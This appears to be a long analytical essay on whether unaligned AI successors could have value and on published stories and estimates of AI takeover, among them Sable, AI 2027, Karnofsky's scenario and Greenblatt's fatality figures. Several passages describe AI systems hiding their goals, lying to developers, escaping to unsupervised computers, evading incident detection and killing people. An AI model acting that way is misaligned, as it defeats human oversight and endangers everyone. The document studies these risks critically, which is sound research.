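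Soares is less sure about ranking humans above aliens. People can care about strangers and even other species, which he attributes to a particular combination of circumstances. Our ancestors' success depended on more than their close relatives, they couldn't calculate exactly what each kindness would gain them, and natural selection hasn't had time to remove the excess kindness. A species with a different history might care only about its own kin. He guesses that most aliens would not be pleased to meet us, and that many would trade with us only because they couldn't easily destroy us. He still expects an alien future to be much better, on average, than an empty one.

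### Four kinds of alien

Soares divides aliens by whether they are conscious and by whether what they build is worth anything. The table gives his guess at how common each kind is.

| | Conscious | Not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| **Turns galaxies into something wonderful** | Third most common | Most common |
| **Turns galaxies into something worthless** | Rarest | Second most common |

The surprising case is a species that feels nothing but builds something wonderful. Soares thinks people might, on reflection, strongly prefer a universe of such creatures to an empty one. The creatures could have a remarkable history, a culture unlike any on Earth and a great deal to talk about. He leaves open how much we would mind that they had no experiences.

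One commenter on the essay pointed out how odd our concern with consciousness would seem to unconscious aliens. If consciousness depends on some small detail of how a mind works, the aliens might adopt that detail in exchange for a favour equally trivial to us, such as building our computers in a shape they liked. Their galaxies would then fill with joyful life, and neither side would have given up much. A deal like this only works if neither party can easily rob the other. Soares expects that to be true of civilisations that have both reached the limits of technology when they meet, but a misaligned AI on Earth would be dealing with people far weaker than itself.

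Soares ranks AI below unconscious aliens mainly because he expects it to build duller things. A lack of consciousness can't be the whole reason if unconscious aliens can be worth having. Evolution favours creatures that persist and multiply over many generations, usually in societies, and he thinks goals formed under this pressure are more likely to overlap with ours. AI developers instead train systems to be clever as soon as possible, often on tasks chosen because they seem to need intelligence. He doesn't think rewarding AIs for multiplying in a simulated world would fix this, because their design would still be very different from that of any biological creature.

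Soares admits that the comparison rests on a single example of an intelligent species, and that overlap could make aliens worse. A species that cares about suffering might want to cause it, while a machine making squiggles would have no reason to be cruel. He guesses that overlap still helps on balance.

His list of differences leaves out one that favours AI. Unlike aliens, language models learn from human writing. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett therefore expects unaligned AI to have preferences close to human ones, though not identical. Barnett grants that a system can learn human concepts without adopting human preferences. But if human writing shapes AI preferences even moderately, the order of the last two places in the ranking is open to serious doubt.

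### Descendants nobody would have chosen

Hanson (2023), in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, thinks that people who worry about strange AI are mostly afraid of the future in general. He observes that most people are vaguely optimistic about the future until someone describes it in plausible detail, which makes them deeply uncomfortable. Human cultures have changed enormously over 100,000 years, roughly in step with technology and the economy, and Hanson expects those to change more than fifty times as fast within about a century. If culture also changed fifty times as fast, twenty years would bring as much cultural change as a thousand years do now. Even if nobody ever built an AI, people alive today could come into conflict with younger, more powerful generations whose values they couldn't accept.

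Hanson sees three main differences between this and a sudden AI takeover. In a takeover, the successors are made of metal, the change is faster, and a single AI is less likely than a whole society to respect the property of older minds. He doubts that the metal matters and finds the speed implausible. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears*, he attributes the remaining fear partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to a dislike of change, made worse by ignorance of what future AIs will be like. Many of his followers replied that human descendants would at least share more of our values than AIs would. Hanson complained that they could say little about why.

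This may explain why people are afraid, but it doesn't show that they are mistaken. Suppose Hanson is right that human values will drift a long way. If we would find the result worthless even after careful reflection, that is a reason to worry about our descendants too, as Carlsmith has argued, not to worry less about AI. If we would come to approve of it, as Aristotle might have come to approve of abolishing slavery, then the drift was progress, but we would still need to know whether AI's values would drift in the same direction.

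A reader of Hanson's post also commented that the death of all humans seemed an important difference to leave out. Hanson does mention the danger to older generations, and he isn't confident that fast-changing human societies would spare them. But for most people, objecting to being killed is different from objecting to cultural change.

His argument is strongest against people who count every departure from present values as a loss, since they would have had to oppose most of the changes that produced the modern world. Soares doesn't hold this view, as he wants values to change a great deal.

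### Successors worth having

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has tried to identify which unaligned AIs we should be glad to leave the universe to. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and aligned AI is worth 100, the future under a good successor must be worth more than 90.

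Christiano doesn't think every AI would meet this standard. People who would be happy for AI to do whatever it likes tend to think of it as a child, but he finds it just as accurate to think of it as a company. In that case, the future might belong to an automated PepsiCo that spreads from star to star, pursuing some strange equivalent of profit. He guessed that the flourishing of unaligned AIs might make up for 25 per cent of the value lost by failing to align them, and said that more thought could lower this figure to zero or raise it above 90 per cent.

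His example of a promising successor is deliberately far-fetched. Researchers simulate a planet like Earth until evolution produces an intelligent species, and watch how it behaves. If its members seem willing to release another simulated species and give it control, the researchers do the same for them. Nobody designed these creatures to want what we want, so they are unaligned, but many people would consider them better successors than an automated PepsiCo.

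One critic replied that predicting how an alien society would behave outside its simulation might be about as hard as alignment itself. That is a good objection to the plan, but it doesn't affect the moral point that an AI can be a good successor without anyone directing it.

According to *Thinking About Morally Valuable Unaligned AI*, a discussion of the essay, Christiano still thinks it better to build an aligned AI, because people with one could take their time and hand over control later if they chose, while a handover to an unaligned AI might be permanent.

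Barnett rejects this reason because it treats the judgement of the human species as the one worth waiting for. He also points out that waiting harms people now alive, who will all die of old age if nothing changes. He then considers the view of a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible sum of well-being, no matter whose it is. On this view, if AIs are conscious and get what they want, their satisfaction counts as much as ours.

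This could be true even of a paperclip maximiser. Barnett imagines a civilisation whose members enjoy making paperclips. He argues that wanting a luxury wristwatch is no nobler than wanting a paperclip, but we don't conclude that the pleasure people get from watches is worthless.

A total utilitarian could still favour alignment on the grounds that people, unlike AIs, would deliberately fill the universe with happy lives. Barnett doubts that they would. Few people are total utilitarians, and people usually bring other conscious creatures into existence for some purpose such as eating them. He expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. He concludes that alignment may be roughly neutral for a total utilitarian, though clearly good for anyone who cares about people now alive, as he does.

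The weak point is his assumption that consumption would decide how much well-being there is. Suppose a galaxy used for ordinary consumption produces 1 unit of well-being as a by-product, while a galaxy devoted to creating good lives produces 1,000. A civilisation that set aside 1 per cent of its galaxies for good lives would average about 11 units per galaxy, compared with 1 for one that set aside none. A small minority of generous people could then produce more well-being than everyone else combined. Christiano dismissed by-products for a similar reason. He thought an AI's projects might happen to involve valuable experiences, but probably not many, because nobody would be trying to produce them.

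Barnett could answer that some unaligned AIs might also be generous, perhaps more so than humans. That is possible, but it is a claim about what AIs will want, so the possibility that they are conscious is not enough to support it.

### Is anybody there?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a society with economic miracles, astonishing technology, and structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth, but no beings whose welfare matters. He calls it a Disneyland without children. Through a telescope, it might look exactly like the flourishing civilisation of unfamiliar minds.

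Barnett thinks such a society would be hard to build even on purpose, because he suspects consciousness arises naturally in minds that are complex enough. Octopuses and humans are widely thought to be conscious, but their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If evolution produced consciousness twice from such a simple ancestor, it can't be very rare. Many leading theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and a machine could copy that processing. According to global workspace theory, for example, we are conscious of whatever the brain makes available to many of its parts at once.

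Soares imagines a time machine to show that something can achieve difficult goals without consciousness. The machine carries out a random series of actions, checks whether the universe is full of paperclips, and starts again if it isn't. Anyone watching the final attempt would see what looked like brilliant planning, although the machine doesn't think at all. A commenter objected that the process would most likely end with an accident that breaks the machine, and Soares replied that the example needs a reset mechanism that nothing can damage. Even then, the example shows only that consciousness isn't logically necessary for success. No such machine can exist, so it is weak evidence of how real minds achieve the same things.

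He also warns against inferring experience from behaviour. Suppose what mattered morally was silently telling yourself "I sneezed" after every sneeze. Seeing a dog sneeze would be no evidence that it did this, because we can explain the sneeze without assuming any silent remark. This weakens the argument from octopuses, which depends on their being conscious. Yudkowsky would presumably not accept that premise, since according to Carlsmith he doubts that even pigs are conscious.

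Soares is 90 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of random superintelligences would be conscious. The other 10 per cent reflects doubt about his theory, on which almost none would be, rather than an expectation that a conscious one would occasionally appear. If the theory is wrong, all of them might be conscious, so the chance that any one of them is conscious could be as high as about 11 per cent (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100). Nobody has a tested theory of consciousness, so neither his figure nor Barnett's confidence deserves much weight.

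What an AI wants may matter more than whether it is conscious. *Losing the Future* (2025), an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that a conscious AI could redesign itself and might remove its own consciousness if experience didn't help with its goals and it didn't value experience for its own sake. The supplement compares a superintelligence to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, which would not have played better if it had felt pleasure and pain. It guesses that there is "significantly less than a 50 percent chance" that a superintelligence would care about consciousness, and a smaller chance that it would care about happy consciousness.

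This forecast is milder than Soares's 2022 essay might suggest, although the two figures measure different things. It allows a real possibility that a misaligned AI would fill the galaxies with happy minds. The supplement would still count that as a tragedy if the minds were endless copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, for much the same reason that Yudkowsky rejects a perfect moment replayed for ever.

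In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith doubts that consciousness matters so much morally. He imagines aliens who inspect human brains, find that we lack the precise kind of self-awareness they care about, and decide that nothing they do to us matters. We would want them to be more cautious, given how little anyone understands consciousness. He thinks we should be just as cautious with sophisticated AIs that have preferences of their own.

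### By whose standard?

In disagreements about humanity's successors, someone usually objects that judging them by human values is parochial, and that a cosmopolitan would not rank a human galaxy above an alien one.

Soares answers that cosmopolitan values are human values. A citizen can prefer that their country not put its own interests first, and a human can likewise care about every kind of mind. This concern for others comes from some humans and may not exist anywhere else. In one of his examples, a species of ant-people that would gladly murder us and lay eggs in our corpses is about to wipe out harmless creatures called Fuzzies. A good cosmopolitan would care about both species and bargain with the ant-people to save the Fuzzies, rather than compromise between compassion and indifference, which would not help the Fuzzies.

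A cosmopolitan can still prefer some outcomes to others. Soares thinks meeting friendly aliens would enrich us, even though they would take up space we could have used. But if our region were three times the size of theirs, he doubts we should give them a third of it to make the shares equal, because he expects most of the value to come from our side and from contact between the two.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks there is a neutral standard to appeal to. It is less effective against Barnett, whose utilitarianism is also a human view and is meant to be more impartial than Soares's. The reply shows at most that people have to settle the matter by their own values, and people reach different answers.

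Carlsmith suggests that the complaint about human bias often conflates the fear that AIs will kill people and take what belongs to them with the fear that they will use the rest of the universe for things we don't care about. To separate the two, he imagines a human sect that loves paperclips. Its members are kind, cooperative and scrupulously law-abiding, and they fill their gardens with neatly sorted boxes of paperclips. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors. He then supposes that they work so hard and well that they come to own most of the economy, and eventually most of the galaxies, without cheating or threatening anyone. Everybody else keeps a large, secure territory.

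Carlsmith thinks turning nearly everything into paperclips would still be a catastrophic waste. But losing the galaxies this way would be more like losing a race for unclaimed land than being invaded, and it wouldn't justify the same response. We may use force against someone who is trying to kill us, but not against someone who is only claiming stars faster than we are. Carlsmith stresses that he doesn't expect misaligned AIs to behave this well.

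The same reasoning creates a problem for extrapolated values. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should extrapolate the wishes of all living humans, because it would be unfair for its programmers to use only their own. Carlsmith asks why the process should stop at humans if, by then, we share the world with AIs whose interests matter morally. It would be prejudice to exclude them for not being human, and if having different values from ours were grounds for exclusion, many people would be excluded too, and eventually everyone except the programmers.

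One practical reason for treating AIs differently is that software is easy to copy. A company that wanted more influence over the result could make a billion AIs that agreed with it. Some limit on their say would therefore be necessary, but that need not mean giving them none. In 2008, Yudkowsky advised against creating such minds until we are much better prepared. Carlsmith agrees but doubts that developers will wait.

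## Stories of AI takeover and what they can show

An AI takeover happens when misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power by means other than deals with humans that the systems honor. The law-abiding paperclip lovers in Carlsmith's example therefore don't take over, even though they end up owning most of the galaxies. A dictator conquering the world with obedient AI isn't an AI takeover either, because the systems are doing what their user wants. A model breaking into a bank doesn't count because it gains too little power. The definition doesn't specify how many people die.

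Anyone telling a story about an AI takeover has to explain the AI's motive, opportunity and means, and why nobody stops it. The last part is usually the hardest to make convincing, because people have governments, armies and ways to switch the AI off.

### Three stories

In the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares tell the story of Sable, a model owned by a fictional company. The company runs Sable overnight on an enormous number of chips to work on unsolved math problems. Training has left Sable with odd preferences that nobody chose. It realizes that it could satisfy them better if nobody could restrict it, and it hides this conclusion. Copies of Sable later escape to unsupervised computers, where they gather money and human helpers. Sable then causes a pandemic. The survivors give it more computing power, hoping it will find cures, and robots replace the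 workers who died. Once its machines can keep running without people, Sable uses the planet for its own purposes and the last humans die.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect events to follow this path. They compare the situation to playing a strong chess engine, where you can predict that you will lose but not which moves the engine will make.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) follows another fictional company, OpenBrain, which uses each of its models to speed up research on the next. During 2027 it builds Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human. The staff then discover that Agent-4 has lied about research into its own workings and has been training its successor to serve it rather than them. Their evidence isn't conclusive, and a Chinese rival is only months behind.

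At this point the story splits into two endings. In the race ending, OpenBrain continues its AI development. Its AI makes itself indispensable to the government, makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and kills everyone by mid-2030. In the slowdown ending, researchers isolate Agent-4 and build new systems whose reasoning people can read. The authors wrote this ending second because they also wanted to show a more hopeful course. But it leaves a small committee in charge of superintelligence, and Rodriguez and Cox describe the scenario's two outcomes as extinction and an "irreversible concentration of power". The committee's rule would not be an AI takeover, because the AI systems obey the committee.

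Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, told a less dramatic story in 2023. In it, ordinary AI products such as customer-service systems sometimes misbehave. Companies train away the misbehaviour they can see and incidents become rarer, but nobody can tell whether the systems have become honest or just better at not getting caught. When a worried employee raises this, a colleague replies that incidents are falling and that competitors would carry on regardless. AI systems come to manage companies' finances, help write laws and run drone fleets. New tools for reading their internal workings suggest that they want power, but people disagree about what the readings mean. Eventually the systems run whole companies and countries. Karnofsky leaves open whether they kill people or merely rule them, and says his argument is far from conclusive.

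The AI's motive has much the same origin in all three stories. Training rewards good behaviour, but a system can behave well for reasons its developers never intended. The stories differ more on why nobody stops the AI. Sable's makers don't notice the problem, while OpenBrain's staff notice it but carry on because they fear China. Karnofsky's companies see many warning signs, but each could have an innocent explanation.

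Evidence that AI abilities grow gradually counts against the Sable story, in which one system has to outwit humanity despite having been given little power. It is weaker evidence against Karnofsky's story, in which people hand over the power themselves. But Karnofsky's story is harder to test, because a falling number of incidents could mean either that the systems are honest or that they are hiding their deception well.

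### *AI 2027* against the calendar

Only *AI 2027* has dates that readers can check. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote it, had written a similar scenario in August 2021. He got many things wrong but foresaw export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. For *AI 2027*, he and his team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

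AI 2027 bases its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 mostly on existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. In the scenario, AI makes the algorithms of OpenBrain, a fictional company, improve 50 per cent faster in early 2026 and about twice as fast by the start of 2027. The company earns $35 billion in 2026.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the scenario's own team at the AI Futures Project, found in February that the measurable quantities were progressing at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that pace, the move from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario fits into 2027, would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The speed-up that AI gives to research scored especially low. Replying to a critic on the blog Second Thoughts, a team member said this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in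 the first place. The team member also said that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the forecast.

The team's forecasts moved later and then earlier again. When they published the scenario, they thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. They added this point to the scenario in November 2025 to prevent misunderstandings. By January 2026, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, they expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034.

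Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved in the other direction, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecast was for when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One reason for the change was that the length of coding tasks models could complete seemed to be doubling about every four months, instead of every five and a half. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and began to estimate directly how much AI speeds up programmers.

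The largest revision came on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that AI companies will probably reach the point in 2027 where they would do better with automated researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. This assumes that nobody deliberately slows development much. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given only a 50 per cent chance of reaching that point before 2029.

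They changed their minds because of a report on progress inside Anthropic by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the company's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI's contribution alone raises the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Lifland and colleagues reckon that the scenario doesn't reach that pace until five months later.

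This estimate is uncertain. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that the multiplier ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how hard the test questions are assumed to be. At 1.1, AI would be adding almost nothing. METR also removed the evidence for its view that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change from the public version of its work. The estimate covers one driver of progress at one company, while the February grading covered many measures, so *AI 2027* can be behind on one and ahead on the other.

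Outsiders have also come to take the scenario more seriously. In 2025, forecasters at FutureSearch thought it far-fetched because they expected research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention to slow progress. A year later they found many of its specific predictions "scarily close" to reality. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months, though many sceptics remain.

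None of this tests the takeover itself. The scenario has predicted the speed of AI improvement fairly well, but its authors say that everything after 2026 is much less grounded. Agent-4's treachery depends on a claim about which goals training produces, and a company earning $35 billion doesn't show whether that claim is true.

*AI 2027* is presented as a prediction, not a recommendation. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a counterpart published by the same authors in July 2026, openly proposes a future in which the United States and China make a verifiable deal and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the proposal's call for an international deal "between all major world powers" to avoid a race.

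### Who means to kill

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) presents stories of how AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans. It groups them by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who. In the table, the examples for AI systems come from the stories above, and the others come from the paper.

| Who intends to kill | Example |
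|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots win legal rights and outcompete people for jobs and political power. Solar panels replace farmland, and people starve. |
| States | Automated armies answer each crossed line with a bigger attack, until the war kills almost everyone. |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight their governments. One releases a disease and tries to bargain with the vaccine. |
| Individuals | Simulated atrocities become a popular pastime, and a small group with AI assistants acts on the idea. |
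| AI systems | Sable; the race ending of *AI 2027* |

The five categories cover every possible case, because either somebody intended to kill or nobody did. Somebody who meant to kill only some people still counts as intending to kill if this leads to the death of nearly everyone, as in the automated war.

Only the last row is clearly about AI takeover. The armies in the second row carry out policies that human leaders gave them, and a perfectly obedient AI could do the same. So preventing every takeover would not prevent every extinction AI might cause. The taxonomy also omits takeovers that people survive and extinction through falling birth rates.

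Sorting by intent works less well for machines than for people. A paperclip maximiser that killed people to stop them interfering would belong in the last row. If the same machine ignored people and its factories made the Earth too hot to live on, the case would belong in the top row, because nobody would have intended to kill.

### Which story researchers believe

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely various scenarios were to be the cause. The scenarios included a single superintelligence, a takeover by many systems that had learned to seek influence, a gradual decline in which AI pursued easily measured goals at the expense of what people cared about, war, and deliberate misuse. Seventy-five replied. The results, published in 2021 as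 *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, showed considerable disagreement about which scenarios were most likely, and most respondents were very unsure of their answers.

The survey's respondents answered more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, and many worked at organisations dedicated to studying such risks. So the survey is mainly useful for showing that, at the time, specialists who worried about these risks did not agree on how they would play out.

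In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked how concerned the researchers were about each of eleven scenarios, rather than which was the most likely route to catastrophe. The spread of false information worried the most researchers, with 86 per cent reporting substantial or extreme concern.

Some respondents to the survey also estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and their median answer was 5 per cent. Others estimated the probability that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10 per cent. The second event is included in the first and so can't be more likely. Naming a cause seems to have made the outcome more believable.

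### What a story can prove

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, complains that claims about extinction are mostly vague and seldom show, step by step, how today's systems could come to threaten humanity. A detailed story supplies those steps, but all of them must happen for the story to come true.

If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole story has about an 11 per cent chance of happening. *AI 2027* has far more than ten steps, so events will almost certainly not unfold exactly as it describes, which its authors accept.

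Defenders reply that they are predicting the ending, which many different stories share. If there were 50 mutually exclusive stories, each with a 1 per cent chance, the chance of a takeover would be 50 per cent even though each story was unlikely. This is also the point of the chess comparison.

The reply works for the parts of the stories that vary, because blocking one means of seizing power does little good if there are dozens of others. But all three stories above also need AI systems that want power their developers didn't mean them to have. If the chance of that is 10 per cent, the combined chance of all such stories can't be more than 10 per cent, however many there are. We know that a chess engine is trying to win, but whether AI systems will try to beat us is a large part of what people disagree about, so the comparison can't settle it.

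Bostrom's good-story bias, the tendency to find a future plausible because it resembles fiction, is another reason for caution. He thought that correcting for it might raise the overall probability of existential catastrophe. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote *AI 2027* in a more engaging style, so readers who find it convincing may be responding partly to his prose rather than to the research. Karnofsky's story of meetings and falling incident charts is less like fiction, so it may deserve more credence than it gets.

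The bias can also make people too sceptical. Someone who has seen many films about robot uprisings may dismiss AI takeover as science fiction, although a film-maker's choice of subject is no evidence either way.

### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that people who expect humanity to survive also rely on a story, which may be just as speculative as a story of AI takeover. The paper describes four such survival stories.

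- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals keep it from destroying us.
- **Oversight:** some systems do want to destroy us, but we can reliably detect and disable them.

Each has its own difficulty. A technical plateau has to keep us safe even from millions of AI systems of merely human ability, whose numbers alone might make them dangerous. A ban has to bind every country, although each would gain by breaking it. Alignment has to overcome conflicts over resources and over our plans to control the systems. Oversight has to keep working for the few thousand years the paper considers. If it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of at least one failure in 3,000 years would be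 about 95 per cent. Better safety technology could lower the yearly risk, but the paper predicts dangerous periods whenever AI abilities advance faster than that technology.

Different stories also support different policies. Suppose a safety device stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the device and destroys humanity. Someone who puts their hopes in a ban might worry that preventing small accidents makes a large one more likely. The paper doesn't conclude that we should let accidents happen, since preventing any particular one may barely affect the chance of a ban. It suggests working out how to turn accidents, or near misses, into support for a ban.

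Cappelen and colleagues estimate the probability of doom by multiplying the chances that each story fails. Each figure in the table is the chance that a story comes true if the ones above it have failed.

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
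| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Humanity destroyed** | **0.01%** | **6.25%** | **21.6%** | **47.9%** | **65.6%** |

For the alignment fan, for example, the sum is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216. The pessimist's probability of doom is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. (The paper applies this ratio to their chances of survival by mistake. Those are 34 per cent and 99.99 per cent, which differ by a factor of about three.)

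The paper rejects the strong optimist's figures and concludes that the chance of destruction is significant, "say at least 5%". Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80 per cent must still give alignment and oversight a combined chance of at least 75 per cent if neither plateau occurs. Otherwise the chance of destruction rises above 5 per cent, because 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

In the paper, "destroyed" covers extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It doesn't cover a world in which AI systems hold political control but leave people a good deal of personal freedom, so a future with an AI takeover could still count as survival.

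The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on how finely one divides the stories. Suppose the moderate optimist split alignment into two chances, one that ordinary training works and another that better methods succeed when it doesn't, and gave each 50 per cent. The chance of doom would fall from 6.25 to about 3.1 per cent, though nothing about the world had changed. Each figure also assumes that the earlier stories have failed, and an AI that had fooled its trainers might well fool its overseers too. If the moderate optimist cut oversight to 10 per cent for that reason, the chance of doom would rise to about 11 per cent.

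Svarc argues in a published reply, *Defending Alignment*, that the paper doesn't seriously damage the alignment story. Conflict between AI systems and people need not end in destruction. Nation-states have long-term goals, favour some people over others and come into conflict with people, but this alone doesn't show that they will wipe us out. Showing that would require describing a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons and the psychology of the people who control them.

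Svarc also thinks that instrumental convergence isn't enough to show that AI threatens humanity. A father needs some power to look after his children, but more power doesn't always help him do it better. AI systems would threaten humanity only if, for a wide range of goals, they did best by seeking power even when this destroys us, and the paper doesn't defend that much stronger claim. Svarc isn't impressed by the paper's examples of failed alignment either. About half of those in one collection are older than the training method they are supposed to discredit. In another source, the researchers had designed many of the examples to go wrong, and acknowledged that these gave little information about how often such failures happen in practice.

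These objections show that the paper hasn't ruled out high confidence in alignment, though Svarc doesn't argue that such confidence is correct. If the alignment fan raised the probability of alignment from 50 to 90 per cent, the probability of doom would fall from 21.6 to 4.3 per cent, just below the paper's minimum.

The comparison with nation-states is less reassuring than it looks, because states need living people to work, pay taxes and fight, and a sufficiently advanced AI might not. Still, Svarc's request for a mechanism is reasonable, and Cappelen and colleagues deliberately leave out how the destruction would happen. The Sable story and *AI 2027* do describe mechanisms, but they give little evidence that AI systems would want to use them.

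## Whether anyone survives a takeover

AI systems that seized effectively all power could kill everyone, but they might choose not to. Someone could expect AI systems to want power but also to care very slightly about people, and so think that a takeover is likely but extinction is not.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research guesses that if misaligned AI takes over, there is a 25 per cent chance that everyone dies, and that on average about half of the people then alive die. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. Because both figures assume that a takeover has happened, a 20 per cent chance of takeover would imply a 5 per cent chance of extinction from one.

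Greenblatt counts people as dead if the AI rewires them into someone very different without their informed consent, or copies their brain into a computer when they would object on reflection. He defines extinction as the takeover causing the death of every human within 300 years.

### Three ways people could die

Killing people might help an AI win or keep power. An AI only a little smarter than humanity could face missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and a pandemic would make all of these less likely. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. Greenblatt thinks a more powerful AI would have less need to kill, and might even want human allies for a while. He also points out that human coups usually kill few people. Some readers replied that coup leaders want a population to rule, while an AI with enough robots would not need one.

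Even an AI that was not trying to kill anyone might destroy the human habitat through industrial growth, either by producing enough waste heat to boil the oceans or by taking the Earth apart for materials.

Finally, the AI might want to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounted to killing them. Humans are prominent in AI training, so a system could develop odd preferences about them. Greenblatt considers this unlikely, because a system that reflected on its preferences would probably settle on something less specific than a preference about the people now alive.

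A weak motive to keep people alive could prevent deaths from industrial growth, because the AI would give up very little by sparing them. The same motive probably wouldn't stop an AI from killing people to win a war.

### The price of sparing everyone

An AI could build at full speed until it was able to make shelters, then move people into them before building further. Greenblatt thinks this would probably delay its expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that the AI would give up well under a billionth of the resources it would eventually have.

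The fraction is so small because the future is so long. If the loss is proportional to the delay, Bostrom's figure for a ten-million-year delay implies that a one-month delay would lose less than one part in ten billion.

Leaving the Earth's environment intact would take more of an AI's resources than sheltering people, though Greenblatt still expects it to take less than a billionth of them. Keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth. An AI that cared very little about people might therefore save everyone's life but still boil the oceans.

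Even a billionth of the 20 billion galaxies within reach is 20 galaxies. One of Greenblatt's readers compared the AI to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents, and so spends the whole fruit budget on peaches rather than 1 per cent of it on apples. Similarly, an AI that mildly liked having people around might always prefer another galaxy. Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an agent will give up a small share of whatever it has. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. So the small share of resources needed to spare people helps only if the AI cares about them in this way, and we can't tell that just from how strongly it cares.

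Greenblatt describes three other situations in which a small motive to save people would not be enough. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay would lose it more than a millionth of what it wanted. Several AIs might be in an industrial race that none could risk losing. Or the AI might intend to save people but never do it, as human organisations often fail to act on very small priorities.

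### Where the 25 and 50 per cent come from

Greenblatt starts with the risk from industrial growth. He gives an 85 per cent chance that the AI has at least a small reason to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that a small reason isn't enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a roughly 70 per cent chance that people survive the growth. He then allows for a 30 per cent chance that the AI cares much more about keeping people alive, and for the possibility that it doesn't want to expand quickly. These adjustments leave a 25 per cent chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

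| Cause of death | Chance that it kills a large share of people | Chance that it kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% | 15% |
| The AI wants people dead | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | No figure, but 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The figures for the takeover itself assume that industrial growth doesn't wipe everyone out. The three chances of extinction add up to 24 per cent, which Greenblatt rounds to 25. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he estimates that about 35 per cent of people die on average. The expected share of people who die is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51, or about half of humanity.

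The next table shows how the chance of extinction changes when one input is varied at a time. The calculation treats the three causes as independent, which puts extinction at 22 per cent before any change. It also assumes, as Greenblatt does, that an all-powerful AI with no reason to spare people would end up killing them all.

| Change | Everyone dies | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|
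| None | 22% | 50% |
| No AI wants people dead | 19% | 47% |
| The takeover itself kills nobody | 18% | 34% |
| The takeover itself kills 60% on average | 22% | 74% |
| The chance of any reason to spare people is 50%, not 85% | 54% | 71% |
| That chance is 12.5% | 89% | 93% |

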